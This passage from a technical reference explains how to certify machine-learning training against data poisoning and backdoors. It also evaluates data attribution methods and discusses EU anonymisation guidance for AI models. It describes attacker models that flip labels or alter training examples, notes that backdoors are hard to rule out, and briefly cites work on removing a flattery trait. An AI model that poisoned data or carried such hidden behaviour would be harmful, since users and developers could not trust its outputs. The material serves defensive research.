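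All these bounds assume that the starting parameters, the order of the data and the training settings stay fixed. They also allow k changes in every batch, and the k examples can differ from one parameter to the next. An attacker who can change only k examples in total has much less freedom, so the certificates are valid but conservative.

The same program can bound the effect of deleting up to k examples. Bounding deletions needs no clipping, because the remaining gradients all come from real data, and it gives the tightest intervals. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a service could keep answering after deletion requests until it retrains, provided each answer is certified against those deletions. This would protect only the answers, because the model's parameters would still depend on the deleted data.

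The bounds also help with a form of privacy that adds noise to each answer instead of to training. For a yes-or-no classifier, the simplest method adds enough noise to cover the possibility that one example could flip any answer. At ε = 2, this means adding noise with a scale of 0.5 to a score between 0 and 1. If an answer is certified against k replacements, the scale can instead be (6/ε) · e^(−εk/6), which is about 0.02 for k = 15. This noise has more frequent extreme values, but the gain is still large. In three tests, this method was nearly as accurate as answering without noise, at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the simplest method needed. However, each answer uses up some privacy, unlike the answers of a model trained with DP.

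### Datasets and certified accuracy

The models in these experiments are small, and training is short.

| Task | Examples in the dataset | Part of the model with intervals | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | One hidden layer of 50 neurons | 1 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | Linear classifier on 32 features | 3 |
| Retina scans (OCT-MNIST) | 97,477 | Final layers of a small image network | 2 |
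| Steering angles from road images | 31,573 | Final layers of a driving network | 2 |
| Movie reviews | 40,000 | One hidden layer of 100 neurons, on features from GPT-2 | 3 |

On the retina scans, Sosnin and colleagues first trained the network without the rarest disease, then fine-tuned it on batches of 6,000 images, 3,000 of which showed that disease. They assumed an attacker might have mislabeled some of those 3,000. Certified accuracy, the share of test images with a correct and certified answer, stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong. Beyond that point, the certificate no longer proves that fine-tuning improved accuracy. Backdoors were much harder to rule out. Even with clean training data, letting the attacker change each pixel value of a test image by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy below 50%.

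On MNIST with flipped labels, Levine and Feizi's vote among 3,000 models gave stronger guarantees than the intervals in every setting. The vote took about 20 hours to compute, compared with a few seconds for the intervals.

Intervals can nevertheless certify a model against a small change to every training example, which voting cannot do because such a change would corrupt every voter. For the electricity data, Sosnin and colleagues obtained useful limits on the model's error even when an attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 records in each batch. Certificates can also measure how far a conclusion depends on doubtful data when no attacker is involved. Lorenz and colleagues used a related method on a health survey of 714 older adults, some of whom had declined to answer questions about their mental health. For 98.6% of test cases, they proved that the model's prediction would have been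 the same whatever the missing answers were. When they instead allowed for respondents overstating their mental health by one grade, the figure was 91.5%.

### The exact method

A certification method is sound if every certificate it issues is true. It is complete if it also certifies every stable answer. Interval methods are sound but incomplete, as the third step of the delivery example showed. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method for gradient training that is both sound and complete.

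Mixed-integer programming finds the best solution to a problem in which some unknowns are whole numbers, such as yes-or-no choices. The exact method expresses the attack, the whole training run and the final test as one such problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker changes it, and further variables hold the changed values. Equations describe every gradient step, which preserves the link between θ and its gradient from one step to the next. The solver searches for the changes that cause the most errors on a set of test examples.

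Any solution the solver finds is a real attack, because training on the changed data would produce those errors. The solver also calculates an upper limit on the errors any attack can cause, by letting the yes-or-no variables take values between 0 and 1. It splits the problem into smaller cases to find stronger attacks and lower the limit. When the strongest attack reaches the limit, the solver has both the worst possible attack and the exact guarantee.

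If the solver runs out of time, the number of errors caused by the best attack found so far and the upper bound on errors are both still valid. Suppose there are 40 test examples, the best attack found causes 9 errors, and the upper bound is 14. The model's accuracy under the worst attack is then between 65% and 77.5%.

The largest problem that Sosnin and colleagues solved was a linear regression on 320 training examples, each with ten measurements of a patient and a score for the progress of the patient's diabetes. The attacker could change 50 of the scores by up to 0.5 each. The worst attack made the model's error swing up and down during training instead of settling. All their other experiments used linear models too, although the equations also cover small neural networks.

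Classification was harder, probably because its error function needs extra yes-or-no variables. With 100 training examples and a one-hour limit, the solver found the provably worst attack only for up to five flipped labels. For about four or fewer, retraining the model on every possible combination of flips can find the worst attack without a solver. The method has a clearer advantage over brute force when the attacker can choose any value within a range, because it is impossible to try every value.

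### Tightness and running time

*Abstract Gradient Training* also directly compares intervals with mixed-integer programs. The researchers trained a ten-parameter classifier for 14 steps on 128 examples, one of which could have a flipped label. The table gives the combined width of the ten parameter intervals at the end of training.

| Method | Combined width | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
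| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Mixed-integer program for each step | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Mixed-integer program for five steps at a time | 52.2 | about 15 hours |
| Mixed-integer program for the whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The full program gave intervals 22 times narrower than the simple method and took about 1,500 times as long. The researchers retrained the model with each possible label flip and found that some flip reached each end of every interval, so these intervals cannot be narrower. Solving the run in blocks of five steps was slower than solving it whole, perhaps because every block after the first starts from wide intervals instead of known values.

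*MIBP-Cert* solves each training step exactly but passes only intervals from one step to the next. On a similar toy dataset, it did about as well as simple intervals when the attacker could shift training points by up to 0.001, certifying correct answers for 82.0% of test points compared with 82.3%. With shifts of up to 0.01, it certified 81.4%, while simple intervals certified 69.0%.

On the small datasets of the 2026 experiments, existing incomplete methods certified no correct answers, because one example in 80 has far more influence than one in 60,000 and makes the intervals too wide to be useful. The exact method works on a few hundred examples but would never finish on tens of thousands, where intervals do work.

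### Obstacles to large networks

The interval method is hard to use on large networks because its intervals become too wide, not because it runs too slowly. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) report that bounds of this type tend to weaken exponentially with the number of layers, and that useful guarantees often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. They also report that the method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, although in one of their four tests each step took nearly ten times as long.

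The number of steps matters just as much. The MNIST classifier trained for three steps and VaultGemma for 100,000. If an interval grew by 0.1% per step, it would be about 10⁴³ times wider after 100,000 steps. Clipping prevents this growth by capping how far any gradient can move a parameter. But once the intervals widen at the maximum rate clipping allows, they allow for any training data, so they certify nothing about the effect of changing a few examples.

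The exact method is hard to scale because it needs a yes-or-no variable for each neuron, for each example in a batch, at every training step. A network of 1,000 neurons, trained for 100 steps on batches of 1,000 examples, would need about 100 million variables, and in the worst case each additional variable doubles the work. Language models also train with an error function called cross-entropy, which these programs can only approximate, so the method would no longer be complete.

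Bounding only the last stage of training helps with all of these problems. If a developer freezes a pretrained network and trains a small classifier on its output, the intervals pass through one or two layers and a few steps, however large the frozen network is. The movie-review experiment did this with GPT-2. If the new classifier is linear, the exact method can also handle it, provided there are only a few hundred examples and probably far fewer features than the 768 that GPT-2 supplies.

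This approach could certify a spam filter or a medical classifier built on a language model. Like private fine-tuning and voting among copies of one model, it doesn't cover the pretraining data. It is also less suited to generated text. Sosnin and colleagues found that interval bounds are weaker when there are more than two possible answers, and even the last layer of a language model has tens of thousands of possible output tokens.

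One proposal is to combine intervals with voting. If each of 20 voters had its own certificate against three changes, an attacker would need to corrupt at least four examples, rather than one, to change a single vote. But each voter would train on a twentieth of the data, so each changed example would influence it more and its intervals would be wider.

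## Estimating influence with data attribution

Data attribution can handle large models because it doesn't provide a formal guarantee. It starts with a trained model and a behavior to explain, called the query, such as the probability of a certain sentence. It then estimates how much each training example influenced the query, and usually produces a ranked list of examples.

Measuring influence by retraining without each example would take about 12.7 billion runs for VaultGemma's training data, and many times more to average out the randomness of training. Attribution methods avoid most or all of these runs.

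### The influence function

Influence functions come from statistics, and they replace removal with a tiny change in weight. Let L(z, θ) be the error on training example z of a model with parameters θ. Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average error over N examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

average error + ε · L(z, θ).

At a minimum, the gradient is zero. The extra weight moves the minimum by a small amount Δθ. At the new point, the gradient of the average error is roughly H · Δθ, where H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. The extra weight adds ε times the gradient of z's error, written ∇L(z, θ̂). The two terms must cancel:

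H · Δθ + ε · ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so Δθ = −ε · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Each example has weight 1/N in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N. Multiplying the shift by ∇m, the gradient of the measured behavior, gives the form that Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, use:

change in m after removing z ≈ (1/N) · ∇m · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The influence of z is the negative of this, because influence is defined as the behavior with the example minus the behavior without it. ∇L is how strongly the example pulls on each parameter. H⁻¹ converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions that the rest of the data constrains only weakly. ∇m converts the change in the parameters into a change in behavior.

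A model with one parameter, θ, shows how accurate the formula is. The model always predicts θ and trains on 1, 2, 3 and 14. If the error is half the squared difference, the best θ is the mean, 5. The gradient for the 14 is 5 − 14 = −9, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 14 lowers θ by 9/4, or 2.25. The true fall is 3, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The formula underestimates the fall because it uses the value of H from before the removal. As the weight on the 14 drops to zero, H falls from 1 to 3/4, and the same gradient moves θ further. With a million numbers instead of four, the formula would underestimate the change by one part in a million.

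More data doesn't make the influence function more accurate for an example that is the only one of its kind. Suppose one parameter matters for a single document, such as the strength of the link between a name and a town. Fitting the document pulls this parameter toward 1, and a mild penalty on large parameters pulls it toward 0 with a tenth of the strength, so it settles at 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Without the document it would be 0, so the true influence is 0.91. The influence function gives only 0.08, because the model already fits the document almost perfectly and the document's gradient is therefore close to zero. The formula is thus least accurate for memorized one-off examples, which are the most important ones to rule out when claiming that influence is small.

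The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum and that the error curves upward in every direction from it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. The usual fix is to add a constant to the diagonal of H so that it has a well-behaved inverse, but this changes what the formula estimates. Dai and colleagues therefore interpret their scores as a model's sensitivity to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of retraining.

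H is also far too large to compute, since it would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. K-FAC, a common approximation, treats each layer separately and builds its part of H from two much smaller tables. EK-FAC refines this approximation. TrackStar compresses the gradients and uses the correlations among them in place of H. Gradient similarity, the crudest approach, leaves H out and just compares compressed gradients.

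### Following an example through training

Other methods use the training run itself, so they don't have to assume that the model has reached a minimum. One step on example z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this lowers the error on a query by η times the inner product of the gradients for z and the query (the sum of the products of their matching entries). TracIn computes this quantity at several saved snapshots of the model and sums the results. It needs a gradient for every training example at each snapshot, but no Hessian.

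TracIn does not account for how later training changes the shift in θ that an example causes. In the model that learns a mean, with a learning rate of one half, each step halves any earlier shift. After ten more steps, less than 0.1% of the shift remains, but TracIn still counts all of it.

Unrolling corrects for this. If the program had skipped z at step t, the final parameters would differ by roughly

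(I − η_T H_T) · … · (I − η_(t+1) H_(t+1)) · η_t ∇L(z, θ_t),

where T is the last step, each H is the Hessian for that step's batch, and I stands for no change. For an average over a batch, the last term also needs dividing by the batch size. Each factor describes how one later step shrinks, stretches or turns the displacement. The developer has to keep a record of the batches, learning rates and intermediate models. A method called SOURCE reduces the work by splitting the run into a few segments and treating the curvature within each as constant.

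MAGIC replays the training run and, without approximating the steps, computes the derivative of the query's error through every update, much as ordinary training computes gradients through every layer. One pass scores every training example, but each query needs its own pass. The scores are still derivatives, so using them to predict the effect of removing an example completely means extrapolating from a tiny change in its weight, as in the four-number example.

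### Learning from a limited number of retrainings

Datamodels treat training as a black box. The developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, records the behavior of each, and fits a formula of the form

behavior ≈ constant + sum of w_i over the examples i in the subset.

The fitted weight w_i is the estimated influence of example i. This approach needs no gradients and no assumptions about how training works, but it needs hundreds or thousands of trained models. Each training example has its own unknown weight, and there are usually far more examples than models, so the fit has to favor solutions in which most weights are zero. This is often reasonable, but it makes the fitted weights weaker evidence that most influences are small, because the method already favors that result.

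TRAK approximates datamodels using only a few trained models. It treats each model's output as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values and compresses each example's gradient with a random projection. This produces a small regression problem, in which the effect of leaving out an example is easy to calculate. TRAK then averages the estimated effects over the models. It requires much less computation than datamodels, but its estimates again depend on a linear approximation.

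### Scoring estimates against retraining

Researchers check data attribution methods by retraining a small model without certain examples and comparing the actual changes with the estimated ones. In the strictest version, they repeat the original training run with the same random choices but leave out one example. The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put the examples in the right order and about 0 if their order is unrelated to the true one. Because the score depends only on order, a method whose estimates were all a hundred times too small could still score 1.

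Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, used this test to find the sources of error in unrolling. The largest correctable error arose because existing formulas describe plain gradient descent, while developers mostly train with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales every parameter's update. The researchers derived a formula for AdamW and compared it with the one for plain gradient descent.

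| Model and data | Learning rate | Rank correlation, formula for AdamW | Rank correlation, formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining on Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
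| Same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), fine-tuning | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Same | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The correction always helps, but the learning rate matters about as much. Unrolling treats each step as linear, which is less accurate for larger steps, and the errors accumulate until training ends. In the small networks, the corrected formula ordered the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate for batches in the last few steps of training, but it did much worse on early ones. Pretraining usually uses higher learning rates and vastly more steps than fine-tuning, so it is the hardest case for these methods, and nobody has tested them on it at full scale.

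Deng and colleagues also derived a quantity that indicates, without any retraining, which examples' estimates are likely to be far off. On the two small networks, its rank correlation with the true size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89. This could help a developer decide which estimates to distrust, but it does not give an upper bound on any error.

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy and compute requirements of attribution methods on larger models. The researchers continued training three language models on 512 sequences of 128 tokens for 16 updates. They then removed each of 50 randomly chosen sequences in turn and measured the change in error on 64 held-out passages. Each method ran on one high-end graphics chip with 183 gigabytes of memory. The times cover all 64 passages and exclude training.

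| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW formula, full gradients | 0.85 in 19 minutes | did not fit | did not fit |
| AdamW formula, sampled gradient entries | 0.76 in 28 seconds | 0.64 in 1.7 minutes | 0.63 in 2.8 minutes |
| MAGIC | 0.83 in 21 minutes | did not fit | did not fit |
| SOURCE | 0.77 in 14 minutes | 0.28 in 7.8 hours | did not fit |
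| EK-FAC influence function | 0.66 in 17 seconds | 0.43 in 7.5 minutes | 0.40 in 57 minutes |
| TrackStar | 0.52 in 34 seconds | 0.33 in 4.8 minutes | 0.37 in 6.1 minutes |

The most accurate methods already run out of memory at 1.5 billion parameters. MAGIC computes its derivative almost exactly but still scores below 1, probably because removing an example is a bigger change than a derivative describes, though rounding noise in such tiny differences may contribute. The test conditions were also favorable, since VaultGemma's training run had over 6,000 times as many updates.

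Attribution methods that need relatively little compute can reach pretraining scale if the developer has enough hardware. Liu and colleagues ran EK-FAC with compressed gradients on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, processing 174 sequences per second, each 512 tokens long, on four graphics chips. At that speed, 1,000 chips would take about a week to score 13 trillion tokens, the size of VaultGemma's dataset. For a 110-billion-parameter model, they would take about seven months. Storing the results for reuse is harder, because the uncompressed gradients of VaultGemma's training sequences would fill about 25 exabytes, even at two bytes per entry.

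Another common test, the linear datamodeling score, trains models on random subsets of the training data. It predicts each model's behavior by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, then compares the predictions with the models' actual behavior. This measures whether the scores describe the training procedure in general. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that the test cannot show whether the scores are right for one particular finished model, which is what a user or regulator would normally ask about.

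They also studied what an outsider can do without access to the model's parameters. An outsider who has the training data and knows the type of network can train a substitute model and compute attribution scores on it, even if it differs in size from the real model. Substitutes of a different type failed, even when the outsider could query the real model and train the substitute to imitate it. Scores computed from untrained networks still carried some information, so part of what these methods pick up must be similarity between texts, as represented by the network's architecture, rather than anything the model learned.

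### What the top of the list contains

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the examples that attribution methods rank highly contain what the model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, deleted every sentence with a certain property, and trained again. If the retrained model lost an ability, the deleted sentences had presumably taught it, and a good method should rank them highly. The properties were four points of English grammar and a large set of facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Each method ranked about five million sentences by how much more they supported the correct answer than a wrong one.

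For the model with 5.6 billion training tokens, up to 86% of the best method's top ten sentences were relevant for one grammatical pattern (why "there are few cars" is fine and "there are all cars" is not). For "himself" and "herself", only 30% were relevant, while BM25, a decades-old search formula based on shared words, scored 100%. For facts, the best result was 35%, and for a model trained on Wikipedia it was 26%. K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

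In the Wikipedia model's top ten under K-FAC, only 19% of sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame these failures on facts on a standard adjustment that rescales every gradient to the same length. The rescaling stops examples with huge gradients from topping every list, but it inflates the score of a single name in a very short text.

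But a sentence without the property is not necessarily a mistake, because "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Facts were hard to isolate for the same reason. Deleting the sentences that supported them lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the models were getting many of the answers some other way.

Dai and colleagues tested such indirect evidence by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contain the construction and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They repeated this for five models of about 67 million parameters. Accuracy always fell further than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by 3 to 44 points (median about 12). Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 reduced accuracy less. So influence functions find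 data that affects accuracy, at least when many sentences are removed together and the models are small.

As with the hidden animal preferences, though, the effect can't be seen in individual examples, because a loss of 12 points spread over 60,000 sentences averages 0.0002 points per sentence.

### Disagreement between methods

If several methods gave the same answer, an outsider might trust it without retraining the model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods to see whether they agreed. Some used gradients, some used the model's internal states, and others used simple word overlap or a separate text-embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets each, then compared how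 the methods ranked 1,000 random training documents for the same queries.

Methods from different families mostly produced different rankings. Gradient-based rankings had almost no correlation with embedding-based ones, a pattern that held across models and mostly across tasks. Even among gradient methods, full rankings with and without a Hessian correction had little correlation.

Schoenegger and Roth found more agreement in a weaker test, which uses one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Accuracy, which would be 50% by chance, was consistently above 75% only within families. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for embeddings paired with word overlap. They suggest that agreement on such pairs explains why very different methods often do equally well in practical tasks. However, the test is generous because it fits the relationship between two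 methods separately for each query and allows it to be negative, so a method that ranked everything backwards would count as a perfect predictor. They also did not retrain models without individual documents, so the study cannot show which family is closer to the truth.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) show how much the methods can differ. They trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts, had it write 25 passages, and used each method to pick the ten most influential training texts for each passage. They then gave the model one extra training step on those ten texts and measured how much the passage's probability changed.

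| How the ten texts were chosen | Change in the passage's probability |
|---|---|
| At random | 8.8% |
| TrackStar | 8.9% |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 29.9% |
| BM25 | 57.0% |
| Their own method | 77.7% |

Their method nudges the finished model toward and away from the passage and looks for the training texts whose error changes most. Taking an extra training step on a text differs from never having trained on it, and the researchers checked the ordering by retraining for only four passages, from a different model trained on books. TrackStar did no better than chance in this study, although it was the best of three methods on facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments. The researchers ran it without its query-specific correction, which may explain part of its failure.

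### Whether small estimates show that nothing dominates

A developer who finds that every training example has a tiny score cannot conclude from this alone that no single example dominates the model's behavior, because the scores may not measure amounts of influence. After the rescaling that Sindlinger and colleagues describe, a score measures only how well two gradients line up. Dai and colleagues rescale in a similar way. Such scores can rank examples, but their size does not show how much any example affects behavior.

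Scores in proper units have unknown errors, and the published tests provide little evidence about the errors that matter here. Tests on randomly chosen examples mostly check typical ones. If 50 random removals turn up no large effect, then at 95% confidence up to 5.8% of the examples could still have one. Dominant documents were rare in the experiment with 400 models by Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, and the example of the name and the town shows why an influence function could miss them. Even when the average correlation is high, the scores can seriously underestimate the influence of a dominant document.

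The estimates also cover only the chosen query. In the example of the inventor's place of death, one document raised the probability of the right answer by 0.28. If the developer instead measures average accuracy over 10,000 questions, the same document's influence is 0.000028. Both figures are correct, but each describes only one measurement, whereas a DP guarantee covers both.

Picking a good query is hard even for an honest developer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that scoring against one sample of text favors training examples with similar wording, when the developer often cares about a broader trait such as flattery. They replaced the text with a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait. They tested this on fine-tuning data that was half harmless and half harmful, such as bad medical advice. Removing the examples their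 method ranked highest and retraining reduced the unwanted trait more than doing the same with ordinary influence functions. So the same training data can look more or less responsible for a behavior depending on how the developer expresses that behavior as a number.

Duplicates cause a different problem, because even perfect estimates of each copy's influence can miss their combined effect. If a model reproduces a passage whenever its data contains at least one copy, then removing either of two copies changes nothing, but removing both stops the model from reproducing it. The effect is nearly as strong in less extreme cases. If a second copy of the document is added in the example of the name and the town, the parameter settles at 0.95. Removing one copy lowers it by 0.04, and removing both lowers it to zero. The influence function's estimates for the two copies add up to only 0.05.

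Developers can search for copies and treat each cluster as one example, but this works only for texts that look alike. The sentences in Dai and colleagues' experiments had grammatical structure in common, but they shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random sentences did, so a search for near-duplicates would not have grouped them. Sindlinger and colleagues list failure to detect group effects among the known weaknesses of leave-one-out influence.

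A low removal score also gives no assurance about how the model would behave if that example's content were different, which is the question that matters for poisoning. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether four language models decline to answer unanswerable questions, selecting 2.5% of the data at a time. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers to teach the models to decline, or not to decline, shifted behavior strongly in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

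Finally, a developer who wanted to show that no document matters could try several attribution methods and publish the results of whichever found the least influence. Using the data from Berdoz and colleagues' test, that developer could truthfully state that the ten texts a published method ranked as most influential had no more effect than random ones. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could select a method to fit the claim they want to make. Fixing the method, the query and the threshold before seeing any scores would prevent some of this, but the scores would still be estimates of influence rather than limits on it.

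Attribution is more reliable for refuting a claim that no single example dominates a model's behavior than for supporting one. If a method picks out a document and retraining without it changes the model's behavior, the document's influence is real, even if the method is unreliable. But as with a privacy audit, finding nothing is not evidence that there is nothing to find.

### Audits for the most influential subset

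A stronger measure, which covers groups as well as single examples, is the smallest number of training examples whose removal would change a given conclusion. Broderick, Giordano and Meager proposed it in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), with economics in mind. They use influence functions to rank the data points, then remove the top few together and repeat the analysis. They overturned results from several well-known economics papers by dropping less than 1% of the data.

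A subset found this way proves that the conclusion is fragile. If the search finds nothing, a small decisive subset may still exist, because ranking points one by one can miss points that mask each other. In the example with two copies, an unrelated document with an influence of 0.10 would rank above both copies, although together they have an influence of 0.95. Checking every pair takes 130,816 retrainings for 512 examples, and about 8 × 10¹⁹ for VaultGemma's sequences.

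Linear regression allows a real guarantee. Its predictions are weighted sums of input features, and the best weights, called coefficients, satisfy a simple set of equations:

sum over examples of (weight of the example) × (its features) × (its prediction error) = 0.

Suppose the conclusion is that a coefficient is positive. To overturn it, an attacker must reduce the weights of some examples until that coefficient reaches zero. If the coefficient is set to zero and all the others are fixed at trial values, every prediction error is a known number, so the equations are linear in the example weights. Linear programming, a standard method, can then find the smallest total weight the attacker must remove for those trial values. Repeating this over a fine enough grid of trial values gives a proven lower limit on the weight needed to overturn the conclusion, apart from a controlled error for the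 gaps in the grid. The limit also holds for removing whole examples, because allowing fractions of an example to be removed only makes the attacker's task easier.

Moitra and Rohatgi developed algorithms of this kind in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022). For some regressions on a dataset of Boston house prices, they proved that the conclusion would hold even if more than half of the data were removed. Such a result covers duplicates and every other form of masking because it accounts for all subsets.

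The difficulty is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. With three features and 100 trial values for each free coefficient, it has 10,000 points. With ten features, it has 10¹⁸. Neural networks have millions or billions of parameters, and their training creates a more basic obstacle. In linear regression, the equations determine the final model for any subset of the data. A neural network's equations have many solutions, training usually stops before reaching any of them, and where it stops depends on the starting point and the order of the data. Learning what a subset does therefore requires retraining, and proving that no small subset matters requires reasoning about every possible training run. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues encode whole training runs as mixed-integer programs, but their experiments covered only small linear models.

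An exact audit is still possible for a linear model trained on a few features from a frozen network, but like the certificates for such models, it would not cover the data used to pretrain the network.

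## Uses in privacy law, copyright and accountability

Regulators, courts and data contributors need different things from a claim about a training example's influence. A regulator may ask whether a model still contains information about identifiable people, and a court may ask whether it contains a copy of a protected work. A contributor may want payment, or want the developer to remove their data.

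### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national privacy authorities coordinate, applied this distinction to AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the data: that anyone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and that anyone could obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. Both must be assessed considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

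Developers have a lot to gain if their model counts as anonymous, because the GDPR then does not apply to running it, except for any personal data that users type in. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), this holds even if the developer broke the law by training the model on personal data.

The EDPB names differential privacy as a technique that authorities should look for, but does not set a value for ε. How small ε must be depends on what an attacker is trying to learn. The table shows the worst case if the privacy unit is a person and δ is negligible.

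| ε for one person | Highest belief that the person is in the data, starting from 1% | The same, starting from 50% | Highest chance of revealing a number that the model would otherwise guess once in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% | 2.7 in a million |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88% | 7.4 in a million |
| 5 | 60% | 99% | 148 in a million |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 2.2% |

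An ε of 5 is still useful for protecting phone numbers, but it is far too large for an HIV clinic's records, because even being in the dataset is sensitive. For those records, an ε of 1 or less would be easier to defend.

The unit of protection matters more than the value of ε, because the test has to hold for every person. If someone appears in 20 training sequences, the basic group rule gives ε = 1 for that person only if ε is 0.05 per sequence. VaultGemma's ε of 2 per sequence therefore supports a claim of anonymity only for people mentioned in one or two sequences, and only for details that are hard to guess. The model can still learn facts that recur in many sequences, including facts about named politicians and actors. A general-purpose language model that answers questions about such people would probably fail the second test, with or without DP.

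The EDPB treats successful testing as evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried, and privacy audits have the same limit. It also tells authorities to examine documents such as code reviews, theoretical analyses and test reports. If these don't confirm that the developer took effective measures, an authority can find that the developer failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB's opinion is not a law, but authorities must take "utmost account" of it, according to *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025).

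### The 2026 draft guidelines

The opinion directs authorities to the latest official guidance on anonymization, which is changing. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July 2026, data is anonymous if no combination of attributes isolates one person's record, nobody can link the data to other records of the same person, and nobody can draw a meaningful inference about a specific person from that person's data. Data that fails any of these three criteria needs further analysis.

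The third criterion matters most for AI models. A footnote explains it with a comparison very close to this reference's definition of influence. Let D be the original data, A the anonymization process, and D′ the same data without anything that relates to a person called John Smith. If an inference about Smith works equally well from A(D) and A(D′), it comes from what can be learned from the data about people in general. For example, if a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain attributes tend not to repay, and applies this to a new customer, the old records do not become personal data about that customer.

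Differential privacy limits the difference between A(D) and A(D′) for every person and every inference at once. A literal reading of the footnote would require ε = 0, but under another footnote the test is whether the data significantly changes what someone believes about the person, in a way that could affect a decision. A small ε rules out large changes of that kind. Choosing the right unit of protection is harder, because D′ lacks all the data relating to Smith, whoever wrote it, and that doesn't correspond to a sequence, a document or an account.

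The other two approaches can help with individual cases. If Smith appears in three training examples, a certificate covering three removals proves that one particular answer would have been the same without him. Data attribution can estimate how much the answer would have changed, with the errors described in the previous section. Neither covers attacks that examine the parameters directly, which the 2024 opinion also requires authorities to consider.

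Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is anonymous only if re-identification is unlikely for every person in it, so good average results are not enough. An attack can succeed by working on a single person, but the attacker must have some way of knowing which result is right. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of a large organization's employees and gets one right, but the attack does not count because they can't tell which one.

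The public consultation on the European Data Protection Board's draft anonymisation guidelines ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The final version is meant to replace guidance from 2014. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the draft allows the same data to be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. A model might therefore be anonymous for a customer that can only query it, but not for a company that holds its parameters and related records. The draft also excludes inferences that anyone could draw from general knowledge, which might help models that repeat well-known facts about public figures.

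In summer 2026, EU institutions were still negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package of reforms that could alter core concepts of the GDPR, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB Draft Guidelines on Anonymization and AI Web Scraping Spotlight Re-Identification Risks* (2026).

### NIST's guidance on evaluating guarantees

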